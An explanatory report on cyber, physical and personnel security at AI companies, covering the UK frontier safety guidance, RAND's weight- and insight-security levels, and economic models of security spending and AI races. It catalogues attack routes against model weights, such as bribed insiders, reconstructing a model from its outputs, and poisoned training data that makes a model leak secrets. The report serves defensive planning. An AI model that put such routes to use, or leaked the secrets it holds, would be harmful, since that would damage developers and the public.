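# Cyber, physical and personnel security in AI companies' product and investment decisions

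## What an AI company must protect, and which decisions affect it

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advises companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, known as frontier developers, to make sure that security is "factored into all business decisions" and to protect their assets with proportionate cyber, physical and personnel measures. This advice takes up one line of the document, which the government published in October 2023, five days before the first international AI Safety Summit. Companies did not have to follow it. The government described the document as a potential menu, which included practices that some developers already used and others that academics and civil society groups were still considering.

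A safeguard is proportionate if its cost and intrusiveness fit the value of the asset and the likely attacker. To choose one, a company has to know what it owns and who might want it, and notice when a decision about a product or a building changes what it owns or who might want it.

The document covers nine safety processes, and security is one of them. Under that heading the government listed eight categories of practice:

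1. Strong cyber security across AI systems, including the infrastructure beneath them and the suppliers behind them.
2. Understanding which assets the company has, and protecting them.
3. Keeping developers, system owners and senior leaders up to date on threats, so that they can make informed decisions about risk.
4. Plans for responding to incidents, and responders with training in AI-related ones.
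5. Continuous monitoring of how systems behave, to catch signs of attack.
6. Helping users to run the systems securely, with the safest settings as the default.
7. Managing cyber, physical and personnel risks together.
8. Controls on the risk from the company's own staff and contractors.

The line about business decisions is in the second category, which is a slightly odd place for it because it applies to much more than an inventory. The seventh category provides a process for applying it. A company identifies and classifies its assets, identifies threats, assesses the risks and records them in a register compatible with the one it already keeps for other business risks. It then plans its safeguards and reviews them when the threat or the business changes. The eighth category includes board-level responsibility and role-based screening that also covers temporary and contract workers.

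### The assets and what their loss means

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. A thief who copies the file containing them has the model and pays only to run it, not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, compares the two costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

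A company whose model weights are stolen still has the file and can go on selling access to the model, but it loses exclusivity. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of the chips that run them, the trained model is the entire product for many providers, and a competitor can serve a stolen copy at negligible marginal cost. The public also has a stake in preventing theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a thief could remove the safeguards from a highly capable model and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that restrains its developer.

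The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing a copy leaving its systems. Most staff can do their work through an interface that never lets them read the whole file.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, offer no such help. A company holds them in code, documents and its researchers' heads. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted twenty specialists. Some said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

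A thief who takes an insight can use it in every model they build afterwards, though it gives them nothing to run on the day of the theft. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, equivalent to getting nearly three times as much out of the same chips each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before publication would have carried the advantage into each later generation of models.

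How much of that value a thief can gain depends on the thief's resources. A training recipe is of little use without chips, data and engineers, though a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. Some insights lose their value within weeks because rivals find the same thing or something better. The public also doesn't always lose when a method spreads. Algorithmic insights include techniques that improve medical reasoning as well as techniques that make weapons easier to build, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ones a company should keep secret.

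The source code for a full training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, too much to memorise, but developers keep it on their own machines. Anyone who steals it gets a working version of the company's methods. An intruder who can alter the code may do more damage than one who can only read it, because the intruder may add a flaw that the company then builds into its own products.

Training data is less exclusive, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. They guard more closely their techniques for cleaning and selecting data, and whatever users have typed into the product. If user inputs leak, the users suffer first. An attacker can also degrade a model by slipping doctored examples into its training data, which specialists call poisoning.

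Computing sites are the buildings that house the chips a company uses to train and run its models. An attacker may want access to the machines to steal a model, or may only want to shut them down, which would cut off service to customers. Both RAND studies concentrate on theft, so they give a company much less help with sabotage.

Key people are valuable in themselves and because they can give an attacker access to everything else the company must protect. Researchers carry valuable insights in their heads, and systems administrators can open systems that other staff cannot. In security, an insider is a person with authorised access who harms the organisation, deliberately or not. The term covers an employee who reveals too much in a conference talk as well as one who takes a bribe. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that a single compromised insider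 could take years of research in minutes.

### Three disciplines, one attack

Cyber security protects computers, networks and data. Physical security protects buildings and equipment against entry, theft and damage. Personnel security reduces the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, through measures such as screening, limited access and monitoring. Protective security means managing all three as one programme.

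An invented case shows why cyber, physical and personnel security belong together. A foreign intelligence service wants a model's weights, which the company keeps on servers that nobody can reach from the internet. The service finds a maintenance technician with gambling debts and pays off the debts. One night the technician opens the server room to a visitor, who connects a device to the internal network and starts copying the weights.

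Every department had done its job. The network team trusted any machine in that room because the door was locked. The guards trusted anyone with a valid badge. The personnel office had screened the technician four years earlier, before the technician fell into debt, and nobody had told the office that the badge now opened the room holding the company's most valuable file. Each team relied on an assumption that only another team could check. Any of three measures might have stopped the theft: requiring two people to enter together, treating unknown devices on the network as hostile, or rescreening staff when their access grows. Somebody has to look at all three disciplines together to find out which measure is cheapest.

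Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 attack vectors, or distinct routes to an asset, and expect a real campaign to combine several from different categories. The specialists they consulted were consistently most concerned about human intelligence work, such as bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates. They also thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend mostly on the defender's lapses. All of this is opinion from a small group rather than a count of attacks, and the group disagreed about physical measures. Participants from the intelligence world mostly thought soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms were essential against hostile states, while some from conventional cyber security doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost.

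### The decisions at issue

Product decisions determine what a company trains, when it releases a model, in what form and to whom. The UK government advised developers to assess risks before they build a model as well as before they release it, since a dangerous model can do harm if someone steals it, even when the company never sells it. The government also advised developers to release models only after security evaluations, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

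The form of release determines where the weights are stored. If customers send their requests over the internet, the weights stay on servers that the company chose. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, the weights are in a building that the customer guards. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot reverse the decision, and RAND notes that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. Decisions about who receives a model are easier to revise, because a developer can release it to progressively larger groups and look for weaknesses before everyone has it.

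Investment decisions include which company to fund, which site to build or rent, and which supplier to use. An investor whose stake depends on one file that can be copied takes on the risk to that file. British security agencies publish Secure Innovation guidance for both investors and companies.

Price is a poor guide to how much sites differ in security. Training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters. *CloakLM* describes serving customers as spreading the same weights over rented chips and shared data centres in many places, where they stay unchanged through millions of requests. A company that agrees to serve customers from sites on three continents will therefore probably have to keep its weights on all three, even if nobody discussed this when making the decision.

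Suppliers bring their own weaknesses, so the British advice was to hold them to the company's own security standards. Software suppliers pose this risk as well as builders and chip makers. An AI coding assistant with broad access to a company's code, for example, may show restricted material to employees who are not permitted to see it.

Companies need not protect everything equally. On RAND's five-level security scale, a developer might reasonably protect its model weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

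### Why late security costs more

Bengio and colleagues judge that developers could make certain security improvements fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say staff vetting is also slow, and advise any company that may one day need protection from capable states to plan for these slow measures now. A developer that adds shielding after a facility is built has to reopen the walls, and may have to hold back a finished model until the work is done.

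If a company delays securing a method, the method can spread through chat channels, slide decks and laptops. The company can then restrict new copies, but the people who learned the method will still know it. The UK government warned of a similar problem in software, where developers who neglect security early on risk designing vulnerabilities into later systems. If a model's weights are stolen, security spending after the theft protects only later models.

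However, none of these sources measured the saving, and there is a fair case for waiting. A company can spend heavily to guard a method that a rival publishes a month later. Strict separation between teams also slows the research that makes the secrets valuable, and even the RAND specialists who wanted strong security did not generally dispute this. The argument for acting early is strongest for choices that are slow or impossible to reverse, such as where to locate a site, how to construct a building or whether to publish weights. It is weaker for restrictions on travel or remote work, which a company can tighten later if it has already drawn up the plans.

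### Why the evidence is thin

Outsiders can check little of this because, as RAND accepts, developers hold information about their threats and defences that they cannot responsibly share. Companies do not reliably inform each other either. According to Gekker and colleagues, a failure or attack that one organisation discovers often remains unknown to the rest until it happens again. Governments also hold classified intelligence on attackers that the companies cannot see.

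The number of thefts of model weights is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in January 2024. These statements can both be true, since a leak need not be a theft. Neither covers unnoticed copying, which can escape detection because the original file stays in place.

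Assessments of these threats therefore rely heavily on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and for a small number of advanced attacks it relied on several experts' word that such attacks had happened. The paper by Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 experts. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclosed that the paper's recommendations could enlarge their market. RAND gave that disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for signs of bias. The people best placed to judge these threats often work for the likely targets or for firms that sell them protection, which gives them a stake in their own estimates.

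## Economic theory: how much security a company should buy

A company should keep buying security as long as the next dollar it spends prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) builds a model on this rule, and other economists have since extended and partly corrected the model. Gordon and Loeb intended it for ordinary business information, such as customer lists and strategic plans. They did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses, so it needs some changes before it can be applied to AI model weights.

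### The Gordon-Loeb model

A company owns something that a thief may try to take. Without extra security the theft succeeds with probability v and costs the company L dollars, so the expected loss is vL. (Strictly, v is the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody launches one, and Gordon and Loeb scale L down for the chance that nobody does.) Spending z dollars on security lowers the probability from v to S(z, v). The company wants the largest possible value of:

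(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before, and that no finite sum reduces it to zero. The best level of spending is then the point where one more dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

An illustrative example uses one of their formulas, S = v / (az + 1), where a measures how much protection money buys. All the figures are invented. Let v be 20%, L $10 billion and a 1 per $100 million, so that the first $100 million halves the chance of theft to 10% and $300 million brings it down to 5%. The best spending is:

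z = (√(avL) − 1) / a = (√20 − 1) × $100 million ≈ $347 million

The remaining probability is about 4.5%. The company has spent $347 million on security and reduced its expected loss from $2 billion to $447 million, which leaves it $1.2 billion better off. Reducing the probability further, to 2%, would cost another $553 million and reduce the expected loss by only $247 million.

Gordon and Loeb's other formula describes assets that become extremely expensive to protect once they are very exposed. At that point, the company does best to spend nothing on protecting them. They give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many people could leak the news that even mild secrecy may cost more than it is worth. The same may be true of an algorithmic insight that hundreds of researchers already know, though probably not of model weights stored on a few servers.

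### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. It is often well below that limit. In the example it is 17%, and it can never exceed 25% with the formula used there.

They left open whether the ceiling holds for every reasonable S. Lelarge, in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), and Yuliy Baryshnikov independently proved that it holds if S is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. To see why, let R be the expected loss that remains at the best spending level z. At that point one more dollar removes one dollar of R, a fraction 1/R. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original loss vL was at least R × e^(z/R). If x is z/R, the ratio of z to vL is therefore at most x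 × e^(−x), which never exceeds 1/e.

Log-convexity is a natural assumption for a company that picks from a menu of independent protections and buys the best value first. It fails when protection comes in large, indivisible pieces. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and still justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition raises this to nearly 100%. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption of steadily diminishing returns. In one of Hausken's cases, early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a lot, and returns diminish only after that.

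Some of the safeguards that matter most for AI are lumpy in this way, since a half-shielded building gives no protection. Suppose the company in the example must pay for a secure site before any protection works. It should pay up to $1.2 billion for the site, which is what security is worth to it, and buy no security if the site costs more. The 37% rule is more useful for safeguards a company can buy a little at a time, such as monitoring.

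### Harm to other people

So far L covers only the company's own loss. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could redistribute a stolen model without its safeguards. Much of the damage would then fall on people outside the company. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

If the theft in the example also did $40 billion of harm to others, the loss to society would be $50 billion. The same formula would then put the best spending for society at (√100 − 1) × $100 million, or $900 million, which would leave a 2% chance of theft. If the company spent the extra $553 million, it would be $306 million worse off, while everyone else would gain $989 million in avoided harm. A careful company with accurate figures would therefore still stop at $347 million. The US Council of Economic Advisers called this "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of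 Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018).

Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added externalities to the model in 2015. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a guide to using the model, also describes this extension. If S is log-convex, the 37% ceiling applies to the combined loss. Here the ceiling would be $3.7 billion, so a company cannot use it to show that it already spends enough. Making the company pay for all the harm would close the gap, if it could afford to pay.

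A similar gap can arise between a supplier and its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice. The businesses bear the cost of these mistakes. The provider can reduce the mistakes for all of them at once, but the fee it negotiates captures only part of what they gain, so it may spend too little. Minimum standards raise spending in this model, though strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's formula for the remaining errors has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's, but the model covers toxic or misleading answers and does not include the theft of model weights.

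### Delay as a cost of security

Gordon and Loeb's model has a single period, so it leaves out any advantage from being first. For a company that trains AI models, the time lost to security work may matter more than the money spent on security equipment and staff.

Sales growth is the main reason a delayed launch can cost a company more than its first month's sales. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million in its first month on sale and $300 million in its twelfth, after which a rival's better model takes its customers. If the launch slips by a month and the rival's does not, the company has only eleven months of sales and loses the $300 million it would have earned in the twelfth. With flat sales of $100 million a month, the same delay would cost $100 million.

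Suppose also that every $100 million of security work delays the launch by a month. Each dollar the fast-growing company spends on security equipment and staff now also costs it three dollars in lost profit. It should stop spending more on security at the point where another dollar reduces expected losses by four dollars.

| Cost of a month's delay | Best security spending | Length of delay | Remaining chance of theft |
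|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $347 million | 3.5 months | 4.5% |
| $100 million | $216 million | 2.2 months | 6.3% |
| $300 million | $124 million | 1.2 months | 8.9% |

In the last case the company loses $371 million to delay, three times what it spends on security, and accepts twice the chance of theft. Much of that lost profit goes to the rival, so society loses less from the delay than the company does. Even if society lost the full $300 million a month, the best amount to spend from its point of view would be $400 million, which would leave a 4% chance of theft.

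The assumption that delay rises with security spending is weak. Security work done alongside training may cause no delay, so a company can reduce the delay from security work by starting it early.

### What rivalry does to precaution

Competition can push a company to take fewer precautions even if it fears the consequences as much as anyone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, between 0 and 1, which equals its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

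A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the two leading teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap d and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected value of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore stays ahead only if s − d is no greater than (1 − e) × s, which means that s can be at most d/e.

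A leader with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can maintain a level of 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can better information about rivals.

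Theft fits this model only in part. In the model a disaster hurts every team, but a theft hurts the victim first, so a company in a race has a selfish reason to guard its lead. Gekker and colleagues warn that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and intensify the race. Because a smaller lead forces the leader in the model to take fewer precautions, security that protects the lead also lets the leader stay careful, though security that slows the leader down reduces that lead.

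There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. Because a laboratory game has no board, regulator or security department, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

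*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. This matters for policy because making companies pay for harm to others would leave the contest in place.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which a company that stops advancing gives up further gains but remains exposed to the danger. In that case, only a growing danger can stop the race, and a constant one cannot, even if it is severe. A company that stops training likewise remains exposed to theft, because it still holds weights worth stealing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a company's internal models create no risk during a lag before deployment. That assumption fits theft poorly, because a thief can take a model that the company has not released.

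### Attackers who respond

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the threat stays the same whatever the company does. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who sees how strong the defences are and then decides how often to attack. It adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment developed at RAND in about 1951.

Suppose the weights are worth $5 billion to a thief and each attempt to steal them costs $50 million, so an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 1%. The other figures are the same as in the example, except that the 20% is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With no added security, the thief does best by making about 14 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. If the company spends $347 million on security, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of success,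 and the thief does best by making about 33 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds falls only to 78%, even though each attempt is far less likely to succeed.

The company does better to spend $1.9 billion, which pushes the thief's chance of success per attempt below 1% and makes the thief give up. Ebel and Mitra call this sum the price of deterrence. In their results, the best level of spending often jumps between nothing and enough to deter the attacker completely, and in some cases it approaches the entire loss L.

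The best level of spending changes again if the attacker is richer or more determined. If the weights are worth $50 billion to a foreign state and an attempt still costs $50 million, deterrence costs about $19.9 billion, twice what the company itself would lose. No smaller sum pays for itself against this attacker, so the company does best to spend nothing on stopping it. Deterrence becomes worth buying once the calculation includes the $40 billion of harm to others. Real companies should not set their security budgets at zero, because they also face criminals and careless staff, against whom modest spending still works.

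In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI tools. The attacker's spending strengthens the attack and makes the defender's tools less effective, and the second effect grows as the defender invests more. Having many possible ways in normally gives an attacker an advantage, but in the model this advantage disappears if signals from each part of the system fully inform the defence of the others. Sharing information may therefore achieve more than each company's private spending. AI companies currently share little information, and each has a reason to let the others pay for the common defence.

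### Losses that nobody can reverse or measure

It can be sensible for a company to wait until it is attacked before buying some defences. *The Iterated Weakest Link* examines whether a defender facing many possible threats might rationally let some attacks succeed instead of over-investing. A bank can absorb the loss from one kind of fraud and learn from it which defence to buy. If an AI company's model weights are stolen, it also learns which weakness to fix, but the thief still has the model.

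Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives the defender separate budgets for finding flaws before an attack and repairing them afterwards. Faster repair shortens the time an attacker has inside the system but doesn't make a break-in less likely. This is valuable when someone has tricked a chatbot into misbehaving, but much less so when an attacker needs to copy a model's weights only once. A company protecting weights should therefore spend more of its money on prevention and on slowing down any copying.

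There is no reliable estimate of either v or L. Bengio and colleagues looked for confirmed public thefts and found none, so a company has no record from which to calculate v. L may also change quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 and companies put far more computing into running their models. The amount a thief saves by not having to train the model would then fall about fourfold each year, and running the stolen model at scale would cost much more than training it had. The loss could be far higher for a model that cost much more to train.

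The Gordon-Loeb formula is fairly insensitive to errors in v and L. If the expected loss in the example is underestimated by a factor of four, the right spending rises from $347 million to $794 million. If it is overestimated by a factor of four, the right spending falls to $124 million. A 16-fold range in the estimate therefore produces a roughly sixfold range in the budget. Errors about how well security works are more dangerous. If money buys a tenth as much protection as the company thinks, the best spending rises only to $414 million, and even then the chance of theft is 14%.

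Some safeguards also take longer to build than the model allows. Majumdar and Chavan calculated how long repeated testing takes to close a fixed set of flaws. With 1,000 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one in any round, about 230 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of closing them all, assuming that every repair works and lasts. If new features keep adding flaws, some may always remain.

A growing company therefore has to budget for the asset it will own when the safeguard is ready. If L is $1 billion today and the other figures in the example stay the same, the best spending is $41 million. If the company's models raise L to $10 billion in three years, it will need $347 million of protection by then. If that protection includes a secure site that takes three years to build, the company has to start building now, when the current value of L justifies spending only $41 million.

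## Expert threat analysis: matching safeguards to attackers

To calculate how much to spend on security, a company needs to know how likely a theft is, but too few thefts of model weights are known to estimate this. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) instead asked specialists how likely a given method is to work if a given kind of attacker tries it. Their answers indicate which methods a company can ignore if it expects only criminals, and which it has to deal with if it expects a foreign intelligence service, but they don't provide an overall probability of theft.

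### How RAND rated the attacks

RAND first sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5).

| Class | Typical attack | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
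| OC3 | A criminal gang, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a company has to consider how much a state wants its models as well as how capable the state is. Insiders are hard to classify because a disgruntled researcher has little money but a lot of access. RAND put them in OC3 because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a criminal gang, although the measures only partly overlap.

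RAND then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that its maker has not found |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting weak encryption |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
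| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Planting code in software that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. The list also includes some AI-specific methods because most of the experts who commented on them thought they were new but likely.

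Next, RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would also require other methods. The score also reflected whether the attacker would think the attempt worth its cost and risk.

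In an example RAND (2024) gave when it announced the study, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software used to build and run a model, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance.

Experts estimated the scores, commented on RAND's drafts and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. The final figures are therefore roughly the centre of expert opinion rather than an average. RAND overruled experts only when their views contradicted the record, for example if they called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

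Each score applies to a single operation, so a state that keeps trying has a better chance than its score suggests.

High costs may not deter such an attacker either. RAND cites a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the flaw pays far less to use it again, although each use risks exposing it. This is a problem for the deterrence that Ebel and Mitra modelled, which works only if each attempt costs the attacker a substantial sum.

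### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can stop the matching class of attacker, OC1 to OC5. RAND assigned the defences against each attack vector to the level matching the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that expects no attacker more capable than a criminal gang doesn't need to defend against those eight.

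| Level | What the system can stop | Examples of what the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely stops criminal gangs and insiders | A restricted interface to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
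| SL4 | Likely stops most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has all the safeguards from SL1 to SL3. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centres intended to run finished models at that level.

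Several of these measures affect decisions that a security team doesn't normally make. SL4 includes vetting investors, so a company expecting state attackers has to do this before taking their money. SL4 may also require changes to how data centres are set up, so the company should find out before signing a lease whether the landlord will allow them. Managers could easily miss that SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

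A company can't compensate for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. Excellent software security won't stop a bribed technician or a thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server.

### What to do first

RAND named seven measures that frontier developers should give priority:

- Keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems.
- Reduce the number of people with access to them.
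- Make the remaining interfaces hard to copy weights through.
- Hire outsiders to attack the defences.
- Build several layers of defence, so that one failure is not enough.
- Set up a programme to detect and deter insiders.
- Adopt confidential computing, which protects data in a chip's memory while the chip is processing it.

None of the seven was in wide use in May 2024, and RAND considered all of them feasible within a year. Centralising the copies is a sensible place to start because many other measures, such as monitoring, depend on the security team knowing which copies exist.

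The second measure was more contentious. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A restricted interface makes the disagreement less important, because it lets researchers use a model without being able to copy the weights.

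RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply. But it advises a company that has to move up several levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures early and in parallel.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls to stop organised criminals and insiders. It adapts them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many security staff already know. They address 31 highly feasible attack vectors, and a company should be able to introduce the controls gradually over six to 12 months.

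That timetable is long enough to affect a product launch. Suppose a company expects to finish training a model in nine months and has decided the model needs SL3. If it has not started on the controls and needs the full year, it will have to leave the finished model idle for three months or run it with weaker protection than it thinks necessary.

The leading companies have not got far beyond this point. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic had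 acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. Anthropic added that it did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI described model security as one of its main priorities, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

These are two of the best-funded companies in the industry, so either SL3 is harder to reach than RAND's timetable suggests, or they have prioritized other work.

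### Levels for methods and know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel set of five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to protect algorithmic insights against the same five classes of attacker. To protect these insights, a company also has to protect its weights, because a thief can work out some of its methods by studying a stolen model.

The twenty participants rated how feasible each attack was and how well the available defences dealt with it. The researchers subtracted one rating from the other to find where a draft level was too weak or needlessly strict. They kept the 38 attack vectors from the earlier study and added six: poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets, former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. All but the first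 work because people can see, hear or remember an idea.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2 the company informally limits information to the teams that need it. At ISL3 it defines compartments, keeps a list of who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, and even a systems administrator in one cannot open files in another. At ISL5 nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

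The higher levels also intrude on employees' private lives. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and mandatory holidays, during which a colleague may notice something odd in the absent person's work. ISL5 rules out remote work on the protected insights and includes on-site living quarters.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to rank the measures within a level. A company can use the levels to work out what it would take to stop a particular attacker, but not to decide which attacker to prepare for.

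### Choosing safeguards step by step

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on physical and personnel security, publishes a procedure for making that choice. NPSA's *Protective Security Risk Management* has eight steps:

1. **List the assets.** These include equipment, data and people with rare knowledge. Staff from across the company should help, because no single department knows everything the company has.
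2. **Rank them** by how much harm their loss would do, both to the company and to others.
3. **Name the likely attackers.** The police, intelligence agencies, other companies and the company's own records can all help.
4. **Assess each risk** by its likelihood and impact, and note how confident the estimate is.
5. **Record everything in a risk register.** It should have enough detail for leaders to make decisions and for an auditor to check those decisions later.
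6. **Choose measures and get approval.** The company starts with the highest risks, checks whether its existing measures are adequate and, if not, proposes new ones to whoever has the authority to decide.
7. **Write down what each new measure has to achieve**, and then introduce it. A vague request can produce something over-engineered that still misses the weakness.
8. **Review the results** regularly, and also whenever the threat or the business changes.

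The second step is important for AI companies because it includes harm to others. A company that ranks its assets only by their value to itself will underinvest in security, as economists predict. If the register records harm to others as well as to the company, the board will at least see the harm it is choosing not to pay to prevent.

The sixth step is to take the decision to someone who controls money and schedules. NPSA treats senior leaders as the owners of the risk, so a security manager should not have to accept a large risk alone because the product team is in a hurry.

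No company can cover every risk, and *Manage risk and threats*, the UK government's advice for businesses of any size, tells them to accept this. A company with only a rough idea of its exposure can use an NPSA tool to estimate the cost of losing a critical asset.

### A start-up and a frontier developer

Two invented companies show how the same procedure leads to different safeguards. All the figures are invented too.

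The first company is a start-up with 40 employees. It adapts open models, whose weights anyone can copy, to summarise patients' letters for medical clinics. The second is a frontier developer with 3,000 employees. It is training a model that it expects to be unusually good at finding software flaws.

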